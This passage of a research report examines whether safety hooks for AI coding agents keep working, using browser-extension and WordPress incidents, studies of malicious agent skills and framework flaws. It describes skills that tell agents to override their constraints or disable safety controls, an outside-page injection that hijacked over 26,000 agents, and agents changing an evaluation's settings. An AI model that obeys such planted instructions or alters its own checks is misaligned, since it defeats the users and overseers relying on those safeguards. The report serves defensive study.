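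The user who titled that thread had just lost access to a site. At the highest security level, people could no longer use NoScript to allow JavaScript only on sites they trusted. They had to lower the level for every open tab or override the new setting and accept some risk. The built-in control was harder to disable by accident than the plugin, but less flexible.

This suggests that an agent framework could show the deletion plugin as enabled in its settings even after refusing to load it. Applied to agents, the cypherpunks proposal would have the framework itself block deletions until the hook had loaded and responded to a harmless test call.

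### Chrome's shutdown of the full uBlock Origin

uBlock Origin blocks adverts and other unwanted content. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Chrome phases out popular ad blocker* recommends such extensions to journalists because criminals sometimes use adverts to deliver malware. People had downloaded uBlock Origin tens of millions of times, but Chrome disabled the full version when Google retired Manifest V2, the older format for extensions.

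A blocker written in the older format could receive each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the newer format, the blocker mostly gives Chrome a set of rules, and Chrome does the blocking.

Google has serious security reasons for the change. An extension that supplies rules can block content without reading all of its user's traffic, so an attacker who takes it over may have less to steal. The newer format also prohibits extensions from downloading and running code, so reviewers can more easily see what an extension can do. Google engineer Devlin Cronin argued that a company can't support an old format indefinitely, according to TechSpot. He said removing the old format's remaining code would make Chrome more secure and reliable.

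The main objection is that rules can't do everything the older blockers did. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* says the change fundamentally limits content blockers, particularly those that rely on dynamic filtering, which lets users change what they block from site to site. Raymond Hill, uBlock Origin's developer, made uBlock Origin Lite for the newer format. But the forum post *uBlock Origin developer recommends switching to Firefox as Chrome flags the extension* quotes him as writing that it was too different to "silently replace" the original. Users had to choose a replacement themselves, and those who did nothing ended up without a blocker.

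Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an interest in weaker ad blockers. This is a reason to examine its arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. The change can protect people from malicious blockers while making legitimate ones less effective. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether the newer format has reduced abuse in practice.

Google warned users well before it disabled Manifest V2 extensions such as uBlock Origin. Neowin's *uBlock Origin developer recommends switching to uBlock Lite* reports that Chrome 127 displayed a warning that the extension "may soon no longer be supported". In *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*, Google said it would direct users to alternatives and let them re-enable disabled extensions for a short time. Companies could get an exemption until June 2025. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Chrome 138 disabled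 the extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025, with no option to re-enable them. Some people found a workaround, which Google closed in June 2026. Google removed the remaining Manifest V2 extensions from its store on 31 August 2026.

uBlock Origin lost effectiveness without warning mainly for people who tried to keep using it. It stays installed on Chrome 138 or earlier but no longer gets updates, so its protection slowly gets worse. People who keep an old browser for this reason also miss the browser's own security fixes. Users can install copies by hand from uBlock Origin's project page, but according to that page, the copies for Chrome usually won't update automatically.

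Google's decision also affected other companies' browsers, because several use Chrome's underlying code. Microsoft (2026) announced it was moving Edge to the newer format, and TechSpot reports that Hill thinks Opera will have to follow. Firefox still supports the full uBlock Origin.

An agent framework's maker might decide that letting hooks run code is too dangerous and accept only fixed rules, though this is an inference and none of the frameworks described earlier has announced such a change. A fixed rule could still require approval for every deletion command, but it couldn't replace a hook that checks whether a folder has a recent backup before deciding whether to ask. A company using that hook would need to learn of the change early enough to test a replacement, or to decide that the agent shouldn't delete files at all.

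### A malicious update to Cyberhaven's extension

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from misusing company data. Its Chrome extension works a little like the deletion hook. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), if an employee tries to move files from an important database to an insecure tool, the extension blocks the transfer or asks for an explanation.

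In December 2024 an attacker tricked a Cyberhaven employee into giving up access to the company's Chrome Web Store account, then used it to publish a malicious version of the company's Chrome extension. Cyberhaven's chief executive gave the following times in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the code became active |
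|---|---|---|
| 24 December | The attacker gains access to the store account | – |
| 25 December, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active | 0 |
| 25 December, 23:54 | Cyberhaven's security team detects the attack | 22 hours 22 minutes |
| By 26 December, 00:54 | Cyberhaven removes the malicious version from the store | At most 23 hours 22 minutes |
| 26 December, 02:50 | The malicious code is no longer active | 25 hours 18 minutes |
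| 26 December, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers | 32 hours 37 minutes |

Browsers that updated automatically during this period received the malicious version. It could steal cookies and logged-in sessions, and Cyberhaven's early findings suggested that the attacker was targeting accounts on social media advertising and AI platforms. In its statement, Cyberhaven didn't report that the extension had stopped enforcing customers' data rules, so a customer who tested it on Christmas Day could have seen it block a forbidden transfer and concluded that nothing was wrong.

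Cyberhaven did not know about the failure for most of a day, and its customers did not know for about ten hours longer. Some customers may have remained unaware even then. In its *Final analysis* (2025), Cyberhaven says some customers reported never receiving the notification emails, while others found them in spam or learned they had gone to the wrong people.

Cyberhaven was unusually open about its weaknesses. Several senior developers had permanent access to the store account, and the store sent notices of new releases to individual users, so the security team didn't necessarily see them. The company removed the permanent access and began forwarding the notices to its security team. It also planned to show customers which version of the extension each computer was running, and to have its separate desktop program check that the extension was genuine. The desktop check is promising because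 an attacker who controlled only the store account couldn't turn it off.

Investigators from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found more than 30 other extensions that might have been victims of the same campaign, with over 2.6 million users in total. The attacker therefore probably didn't choose Cyberhaven because it made a security product. Protective extensions were exposed to the same trick as any others because their developers used the same store.

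Comparing versions, as Pantelaios and colleagues did, might have caught this update. In *Moving up the Assemblyline*, a blog post from the security company Red Canary, Wilkins tested five alert rules, and the malicious Cyberhaven update triggered all of them. He already knew which updates were malicious when he ran the test, which weakens this evidence. The rule that caught all five of his known attacks also seems to have raised an alert on about a third of the 2,850 updates he compared, which would leave many alerts to review.

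An attacker could plausibly do the same to the publisher of an agent plugin. Hooks often have their user's full access to files, so the attacker might be able to steal more than web sessions. The company with 1,000 machines would then need to know which of them had loaded the bad version, and when. A record of each machine's current version wouldn't be enough, because a machine that had since updated would look clean. The company should also give the plugin's publisher an emergency contact whose messages reach the security team.

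### A login flaw in Really Simple Security

A coding mistake can also make a protective plugin dangerous. Really Simple Security, a WordPress plugin on more than four million sites, offers two-factor authentication, which asks people for a second proof of identity when they log in. In November 2024 Wordfence disclosed a flaw in this feature that could let an attacker log in as any user, including an administrator, without the password.

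The flaw affected only sites that had turned on two-factor authentication, so owners who had taken this extra precaution were in more danger than those who had not. WordPress.org considered it serious enough to push a corrected version to sites without waiting for their owners to act.

This kind of failure is easy to miss because the plugin doesn't crash. Its settings page looks normal, ordinary users still have to provide a second authentication factor, and the attacker's login may look like an administrator's. The forced update fixed the vulnerability but, as in the Essential Plugin case, may not have reversed changes an intruder had already made.

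The likely counterpart, again by inference, is a safety plugin that adds a new way to approve an agent's actions. Suppose the company extends its deletion plugin so that managers can approve requests from their phones. If the plugin doesn't properly check who is answering, an outsider could approve a deletion that the ordinary prompt would have left to the employee. The company can still add such features, but it should examine the code that grants approval more carefully than the code that asks for it, because a mistake in granting approval could give a stranger control, not just cause a missed prompt.

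### Extensions that remove websites' protections

In the last kind of failure, one plugin weakens a protection that somebody else provides. Websites can send pages with security headers, which are instructions that the browser enforces. One common header, the Content Security Policy, limits which scripts a page may run. Another prevents other sites from displaying the page inside their own, which criminals do to trick people into clicking on things they can't see. An extension with the right permissions can change or delete these headers before the browser acts on them.

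Agarwal (*Helping or Hindering?*, 2022) searched for extensions that did this in three copies of the Chrome Web Store, from June 2020, February 2021 and January 2022. He selected extensions with permission to change headers, then added code that recorded the headers before and after each extension handled them. He loaded the extensions in a browser that visited the websites they worked on, or 100 of the most popular sites if they worked on every site.

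He found 1,129 extensions that altered at least one security header. Of these, 867 changed headers that websites send to the browser, 315 changed headers that the browser sends to websites, and 53 did both. The most common target was the Content Security Policy, which 507 extensions altered and 205 removed entirely from at least some pages.

Most of the developers seem to have meant no harm. Agarwal examined 50 of the extensions by hand and concluded that 44 changed headers to provide the features they advertised, such as highlighting text or showing several pages in one tab. He also wrote to the developers of 374 Chrome and Firefox extensions. Only 30 replied, but 24 of those gave an ordinary reason for changing the headers, and some hadn't known that the change affected security.

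Many of the header changes were much broader than the features required. Loop11 User Testing, for example, promised to stay dormant except during tests the user had agreed to, but it altered headers on every page whenever it was enabled. In 2020, Fair AdBlocker, which had more than a million installations, removed the Content Security Policy from Google, eBay and many other sites. People may have installed it partly for safety, but it was weakening another safeguard. Its developer had fixed this by 2021.

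Some of the 1,129 extensions, including NoScript, changed headers to make pages safer. A weaker header matters only if an attacker finds a way to exploit the page, and Agarwal didn't measure how often that happened. He also missed extensions that altered headers only after a user changed a setting, so the number that altered headers was probably higher.

In these failures, the page looked normal and the website had sent the right instructions, so the site's owner and the visitor had almost no reason to suspect a problem. Permissions gave little warning either. Between the first and second copies of the store, 56 extensions that already had the necessary permissions began altering security headers, and another 49 did so between the second and third.

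Notifying developers helped only a little. Agarwal contacted the developers of 327 Chrome extensions after his first analysis in 2021, and 220 of those extensions were still altering headers in January 2022. Altering headers gave these developers a working feature but exposed users and websites to the risk.

An agent plugin could weaken a safety control for equally ordinary reasons, although this too is an inference. A developer whose test-running plugin keeps triggering approval prompts might add a broad rule to the user's settings that allows commands without a prompt. The employee who installed the plugin would get a useful testing tool and the promised reduction in interruptions. As with the broad rules that users write themselves, the harm would appear only if the deletion hook failed open.

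The company could miss this if it tested the deletion hook only on a clean machine. It would need to repeat the test with the other plugins employees use, once with the hook working and once with its script missing, and compare the permission settings before and after installing each plugin.

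## Measurements and incidents in agent plugin marketplaces

Other plugins on an employee's machine can also be malicious, and they often run with the same access as the deletion hook. A malicious one might change the agent's settings or the hook's files. Researchers have scanned more than a million agent skills, and their estimates of the share that is unsafe range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because they counted different things. They have usually confirmed well under 1% as malicious, though a few campaigns account for much of the malware and have reached many users.

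Most of these studies examined skills rather than whole plugins. The results are still relevant because plugins often contain skills, and a skill can include scripts and hooks.

### A survey of 31,132 skills

In December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 of them for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The skills came from two websites that list skills from public code repositories without requiring a security review. The researchers kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, skills that weren't in English, skills with very short instructions, and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared.

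They classified the skills in two steps and then checked the results by hand.

1. One scanner searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 kinds of suspicious pattern, such as code that reads passwords. A second tool looked for hidden text and manipulative instructions. Together they picked out 12,847 skills.
2. An AI model read each of these and judged whether it had a vulnerability. It flagged 8,126, or 26.1% of all the skills.
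3. Two security researchers labelled a separate set of 200 skills without seeing the system's answers. Of the skills in this set that the system flagged, 86.7% really had a vulnerability, and the system found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones.

Allowing for these errors, the researchers estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills had a vulnerability.

The most common problems were ways to leak data, found in 13.3% of skills, and ways to gain more access than the task required, found in 11.8%. At least one high-severity pattern appeared in 5.2% of skills. Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns but no high-severity ones, and 12.8% had only low-severity patterns. A typical low-severity problem was depending on a third-party package without pinning its version.

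Of the skills with scripts, 40.6% were vulnerable, compared with 24.2% of those that contained only instructions. The paper describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that number is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.7. Part of the difference may arise because scripts give a scanner more text to search for patterns. A deletion plugin has to run code, so it is probably more like the skills with scripts.

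The vulnerability rate was 41.4% for skills updated in the previous 90 days and 43.7% for the rest, too small a difference to treat a recent update as a sign of safety. Both rates are far above the overall 26.1%, so they must come from a smaller group of skills.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not anybody intended it. A malicious skill is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. If the deletion plugin uses a text-processing package without pinning its version, the plugin is vulnerable even if its author is honest, because someone who took over the package could change what the hook does.

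Liu, Wang and colleagues overstate their evidence when they describe the 5.2% of skills with high-severity patterns as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". They assigned severity by type of pattern, so a skill could get a high rating for collecting credentials even if it had a legitimate use for them. When they reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. The evidence on the other 64 was ambiguous, so some of those may also have been malicious.

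Security tools were especially hard to classify. In a sample sorted by purpose, the system flagged 67.4% of security skills, the highest rate of any category. The researchers reviewed 60 flagged security skills and judged that 68.3% were behaving as legitimate tools. A program that tests a company's defences can look malicious because it has to search for exposed passwords. A scanner could mistake a safety plugin for malware for the same reason.

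### Testing what skills do

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two websites in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, and recorded whether it tried to steal the credentials or did anything else alarming. At least one warning sign appeared for 762 skills. Two researchers examined them all and confirmed that 157 were malicious, which is 0.16% of the full collection. The websites later removed all 157.

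The researchers call 157 a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills that their test hadn't confirmed, and judged that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, the test missed about 78, and the true share is closer to 0.24%.

A much larger uncertainty is that the test never activated some of the code or instructions in 93.2% of the reviewed skills. If all of this dormant material were harmful, about 4% of the full collection would be malicious. It is very unlikely that all of it was harmful, but the study doesn't establish how much was harmless.

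One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, most of which imitated well-known brands using the same template. The skills' instruction files contained 84.2% of the problems, compared with 8.5% in scripts. A security team that reads only a plugin's code could therefore miss most of what this kind of attacker does.

A few of the malicious skills interfered with safety controls. One was described as a tool for making AI more truthful but instructed the agent to override its existing constraints. Another used Claude Code's hooks to watch every tool call and send the results to an outside server. A third prevented the agent from asking its user questions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also lists disabling safety controls among the goals of the 82 hidden malicious skills it describes. These cases are rare, but they show that a malicious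 skill could interfere with the deletion hook as well as steal data.

### Scanners and repository context

Many marketplaces publish scan results, some of which make skills look extremely dangerous. In March 2026, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared the scanners' results. OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. One commercial scanner flagged only 3.8% on another marketplace, Skills.sh.

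The scanners' results also differed for individual skills. Five scanners had checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. For 72% of the flagged skills, only one scanner had flagged the skill.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners were missing context. A skill that uploads a user's files looks alarming by itself, but is ordinary if it belongs to a backup service's project. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, they had an AI model compare the skill with the documentation and code in its repository. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign.

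The 0.52% is a share of the skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It may be too low, because the model saw at most a few hundred lines from each repository and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The figure also excludes ClawHub, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare them with. Attackers had run a large campaign on ClawHub only weeks earlier.

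The study found a different weakness in how marketplaces source their skills. Two marketplaces listed 121 skills from seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and told the marketplaces. Abandoned WordPress plugins created a similar risk in 2024.

### Problems inherited from other skills

A skill can also be unsafe because of something it relies on. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1,434,046 skills listed in June 2026. Of these, 36.6% relied directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service. Only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies, so the researchers had to work out most of them from the skills' instructions and scripts.

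They then searched each skill and all its dependencies for suspicious patterns. For example, 6,097 skills were connected to instructions for running code from elsewhere, 3,888 of them only through a dependency. Across six kinds of pattern, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only in their dependencies, so someone who read just the skills' own files would have missed it.

These patterns are warning signs, but most of the skills that contain them are probably harmless. Far fewer skills were connected to ones that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. Jia and colleagues found 194 such skills, 26 of which were connected only through a dependency.

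Reading the deletion plugin's hook may not be enough to judge whether it is trustworthy. A ten-line hook that loads a large package is only as trustworthy as that package, which may load several others. A hook with no dependencies is much easier to check.

### Why the rates differ

Two further studies widen the range of estimates. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of 150,108 skills that flagged 620, of which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stricter audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills, in which more than 90% of the popular ones failed.

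| Source | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Popular skills among 2,500 from ClawHub | Skills that failed a strict audit | Over 90% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Skills with any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Skills with a high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged | Cases still suspicious in context | 0.52% |
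| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Skills that a detector flagged and reviewers confirmed as malicious | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Skills that researchers ran and confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |

The definition of "unsafe" explains most of the differences. A careless author's skill can count towards the 26.1%, but not towards the 0.16%.

The share of skills that an audit rejects also depends on how it combines its checks. In the first stage of the audit by Guo and colleagues, a skill fails if any one check rejects it. If there were ten independent checks and each wrongly rejected 5% of harmless skills, about 40% of harmless skills (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would fail at least one. Such strict auditing can help researchers decide what to inspect, but it gives little information about how many skills are malicious.

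Even a fairly accurate scanner will mostly produce false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It produces 160 correct alerts and 4,992 false ones, so only about 3% of its alerts are correct. In a real scan, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed a similar share, 3.7%, of the skills their first scan had flagged.

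The confirmed rates of 0.16% and 0.27% are the best estimates of how often a skill in an open registry is malicious, though both are probably too low. If 1,000 employees at a company each installed five skills at random, a rate of 0.16% would mean about eight malicious installations. The actual number could differ because employees don't choose at random and attackers try hard to make their skills look popular.

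The risk should be lower in a more controlled catalogue. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's community marketplace pins nearly every plugin to an exact version of its code.

### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

ClawHub had the best-documented outbreak. Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills there at the start of February 2026 and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. That rate is far above the other confirmed rates, but 335 of the 341 malicious skills came from one campaign. Without it, the rate would have been 6 out of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to what researchers found elsewhere.

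The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media managers, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). By 5 February, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, so each attempt took very little effort.

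OpenClaw responded by announcing that VirusTotal would scan every skill on the marketplace. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scan rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily in case they change. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning is "not a silver bullet", and later evidence supports them. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces that already claimed to run security checks.

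In July 2026, another campaign used a malicious skill on Skills.sh to steal credentials from developers' computers and automated systems. Li and colleagues report that it gained more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. They also list the campaign among those that manipulated popularity rankings, so it may have affected far fewer people.

The platforms hosting the skill removed it within twelve hours of learning about it. Copies that people had already installed stayed in place, as they do when a WordPress plugin is closed, and copies on other sites also remained.

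### A compromised coding assistant and a malicious tool server

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install as a code editor extension. In July 2025, someone obtained an access token and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025), the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code. The code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so it did not change customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

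The code had already passed through the release process, and the attacker's mistake prevented the harm. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. If those dates are right, a company that waited seven days before installing each release would have avoided the bad version by one day.

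Agents can also get tools from a tool server, a separate program that connects them to a service such as email. The security company Snyk reported that a malicious one, postmark-mcp, collected its users' emails. Jia and colleagues later found that a published skill still referred to this server, and that other skills relied on that skill without naming the server. A company that searched its plugins for the server's name could therefore have missed some affected ones.

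### Advisories on hooks and project configuration

A framework vulnerability can let other people's hooks or settings take effect without the user's consent. Li and colleagues describe two such flaws in Claude Code, both of which Anthropic has fixed. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related flaw in the software that supports Amazon Q Developer's plugins.

| Product and source | Possible consequence | Affected versions | Fixed in |
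|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 (Li and colleagues) | A project's hooks could run commands before the user agreed to trust the project | Before 1.0.111 | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 (Li and colleagues) | A project's settings could expose the user's credentials before the user received any notice | Before 2.0.65 | 2.0.65 |
| Language Servers for AWS, CVE-2026-12957 (AWS) | Commands in a project's configuration could run automatically once the user trusted the project | Before 1.65.0 | 1.65.0 |

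The first flaw took effect before the user could refuse, so fixing it made the trust prompt meaningful again. The AWS flaw required the user to trust the project, but someone who agrees to open a colleague's project may not expect it to run commands.

The AWS case also shows a drawback of holding back updates. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May, which most users received automatically. AWS published its advisory on 23 June. A company that had pinned the old version and waited for an advisory before updating would have remained exposed for six weeks after the patch was released.

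In an earlier advisory, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that some commands in Amazon's coding tools could run without human confirmation.

None of these four flaws involves a protective hook failing to run. The known cases of such failures come from bug reports, such as those on Cursor's forum, and from the experiments by Xia and colleagues. A security team that follows only official advisories might miss them.

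Agents can also change settings themselves. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November 2026, agents running on the company's research computers changed an evaluation's settings in July.

### Whether safety plugins stay in force

These studies and incidents mostly concern plugins as a source of danger. Very few researchers have measured whether a plugin meant to provide protection continues to do so.

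*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of agent plugins as complete packages. It examined how developers maintained 8,351 Claude Code plugins, some of which included hooks. Developers made nearly nine times as many changes in March 2026 as in October 2025. Only 6% of the code repositories had exactly one recorded change to their plugins.

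A comparison with the Chrome Web Store, where most extensions had never received an update, unfairly favors the plugins, because Hereiz and colleagues included only repositories with at least ten GitHub stars, which excluded 81.7% of those they found. A recorded change also doesn't necessarily reach users in a release. The researchers didn't test whether any of the hooks ran.

Of the marketplaces measured, 72.1% offered only one plugin. In many of these, the plugin's author probably also runs the marketplace, so a version pin gives much less protection against a stolen account.

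*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring protection. It checked 40 agent frameworks for ten security mechanisms, and about half of the mechanisms it could confirm were off until users turned them on. It also reports 2,500 trials on six frameworks with particular settings switched on or off. Turning on automatic approval, so that the agent no longer stopped to ask, raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%.

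This is good evidence that losing an approval step can matter a great deal. But Zhu and colleagues tested settings built into the frameworks, not plugins, and chose which settings were on in each trial, so their results can't show how often a control still works months after it is installed.

The most direct evidence comes from a very small experiment. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes trials in which agents rebuilt apps while a hook was meant to enforce a rule protecting certain files. The researchers recorded whether the hook was working in each trial. In the ordinary trials, either the hook was not working and the agent broke the rule, or the hook was working and the agent never tried to break it. Without that record, the hook could easily have been credited with preventing violations that no agent had attempted.

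The researchers then ran four more trials in which they confirmed that the hook was working and told an agent to try to change a protected file. The hook blocked two of the attempts. In the other two, the agent used a type of tool call that the hook didn't cover. Four trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the design distinguishes a disabled hook from one that is working but bypassed.

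A company could use the same design on a larger scale. Suppose each of its 1,000 machines sends the deletion hook a harmless test call every day for 30 days. If 600 of the 30,000 tests fail, the hook was working 98% of the time on average. The company would also want to know whether the failures came from 20 machines that were unprotected all month or from 600 machines that each missed one day. In the first case, it should find out how long it would have taken someone to notice without the tests.

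## Evidence on remedies

Stores, company administrators and framework makers have proposed or tried remedies, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers know most about store measures, which mainly address subversion. Enforcement outside the plugin could limit the harm from all three kinds of failure, but few people have measured its effect, so the case for it rests mostly on design arguments.

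### Review before an update reaches users

WordPress.org now holds each plugin release while several AI models and a security scanner examine the changes. If a release gets a high risk score, WordPress.org blocks it, and sites keep their existing version, according to *Automated Security Review*.

Human reviewers couldn't do this work alone. In May 2026 the WordPress.org team did nearly 3,000 first reviews of new plugins, a record, according to *Update on the status of the team* (2026). That is just under 100 a day, while developers release hundreds of updates a day. A surge in submissions also lengthened Chrome's review times, according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026). Google has since changed its review process and set a default limit of two extensions per publisher.

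The best evidence for holding updates is the July 2026 attack on the WordPress plugin Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, which WordPress.org stopped before the hold ended. But this is only one case. The hold also doesn't cover people who install a release by hand, so Wordfence still advised site owners to remove the plugin. The plugin's developer objected that this advice spread fear unnecessarily, since the malicious version had never gone out as an update.

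Holding every release also delays security fixes. Over 17 days in July, Rafaela tracked 81 releases that fixed publicly disclosed flaws (*Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, 2026). These releases waited as long as routine ones, about 24.4 hours at first and 6.8 hours after WordPress.org shortened the hold. Nine of the fixes were for flaws rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Rafaela works for Patchstack, which sells protection against such flaws, but she acknowledges that the company looked for attacks on these flaws during the holds and found none.

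She argues that the hold protected a plugin with 20,000 installations while delaying fixes for plugins with 9.9 million. These numbers aren't really comparable, because a hostile release can compromise every site that installs it, while the 9.9 million includes sites that weren't running a vulnerable version. Her proposal to speed up confirmed security fixes is still reasonable if WordPress.org checks them first, since an attacker could describe a hostile release as a fix.

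A six-hour hold has very little downside for the deletion plugin, because the plugin is mainly meant to catch an agent's mistakes, not to stop attackers.

Store review has other gaps. In December 2025, researchers exposed a Chrome extension for copying users' chatbot conversations. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) found it back in the store in August 2026, distributing a malicious version. Store review can't cover releases that a vendor distributes itself, like ShapedPlugin's paid plugins. A marketplace could also test each release of a deletion hook on a set of sample deletions, which would catch a hook that approved every deletion.

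Stores can also prohibit plugins from undermining other people's safeguards. Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* announced a ban on extensions designed to bypass the protective measures of AI services. An agent marketplace could similarly ban plugins that interfere with other plugins' hooks, which would give reviewers a clear reason to remove them.

### Limits on code from outside the package

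Manifest V3 prohibits extensions from downloading new code after review, since review would otherwise achieve little. It also stops them from turning text into code as they run.

Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, tested how many malicious extensions still work after the change. They used a program to convert 517 known malicious extensions from the older format, then ran each one in a browser. After conversion, 154 (29.8%) still showed malicious behaviour. With one further modification, the number rose to 290 (56.1%).

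The paper's headline claim is that Manifest V3 removed or replaced 87.8% of the browser functions linked to abuse, but its tables don't support this. They list nine such functions, and 87.8% appears in them only as the share of extensions (454 of 517) that used one function, which runs text as code. Manifest V3 prohibits extensions from using that function, so the ban could have affected most of the extensions sampled.

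The survival rates are also hard to interpret. A converted extension might have failed because Manifest V3 blocked its harmful behaviour or because the conversion program broke it. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by also converting harmless extensions and counting how many broke, but they report no such test. Criminals can rewrite their code by hand, so they could probably adapt more than 56% of these extensions.

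More importantly, the researchers didn't submit the extensions to the store, so the study can't show whether the code rule helps reviewers catch more malware.

Newer evidence suggests that many malicious extensions still get past reviewers. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones, coincidentally the same number as in the earlier study. By early 2024, about nine in ten new extensions already used Manifest V3, so most of the 154 probably did too. They make up 2.8% of the sample, but criminals may favour fashionable subjects, so the rate for the whole store could be lower. Nobody appears to have compared the total amount of malware before and after the move to Manifest V3.

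Attackers can also have an extension download data instead of code. LayerX describes extensions that regularly fetched a settings file, which let the attacker change what users saw on web pages without submitting an update.

An agent marketplace would have to apply this kind of rule to instructions as well as code. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 test in which Air Security researchers published a skill whose files were harmless but told agents to consult an outside page. After the skill passed review, the researchers made the page malicious and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners applied to the skill had found a problem.

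Banning all outside instructions would break many skills. Air Security found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or about 12%, relied on at least one outside source that could change without warning. A deletion hook needs no outside instructions, so a company could apply the ban to it with almost no disruption.

### Signing, logins and publishing rights

Google signs extensions automatically when developers upload them, so by default anyone who gets into a developer's account can have a hostile release signed. Since May 2025, developers have been able to prevent this, as Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains. The developer gives Google a public key and keeps the matching private key. Google then rejects any upload not signed with that private key.

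This could stop an attack like the one on Cyberhaven if the attacker can't also get the private key. It doesn't help if the developer sells the extension, because the buyer can get the key as part of the sale. The feature is optional, and there seem to be no public figures on how many developers use it or how many attacks it has stopped. Li and colleagues add that a signature on a skill verifies who wrote it but doesn't make the skill safe or cover anything the skill fetches later.

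WordPress.org began requiring two-factor login for plugin authors in October 2024, a few months after an attacker got into five accounts through reused passwords. *Upcoming security changes for plugin and theme authors on WordPress.org* (2024) acknowledges that, for technical reasons, the second factor can't protect the repositories where authors upload code. WordPress.org introduced a separate password for those repositories, so at least a password stolen from another website won't work there. Since December 2024, authors have also needed two-factor login to close or transfer a plugin, according to *Changeset 14300* (dd32, 2024).

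These measures did not end account attacks, since the July 2026 attacker probably used the developer's account almost two years after the new rule. The attacker's method is not public, so the repository gap may or may not have been the cause.

Stricter login requirements can also lock out the real author. WordPress.org warns that people who lose both their second factor and their backup codes may struggle to get back into their accounts. If that happened to the author of the deletion plugin, urgent fixes would have to wait.

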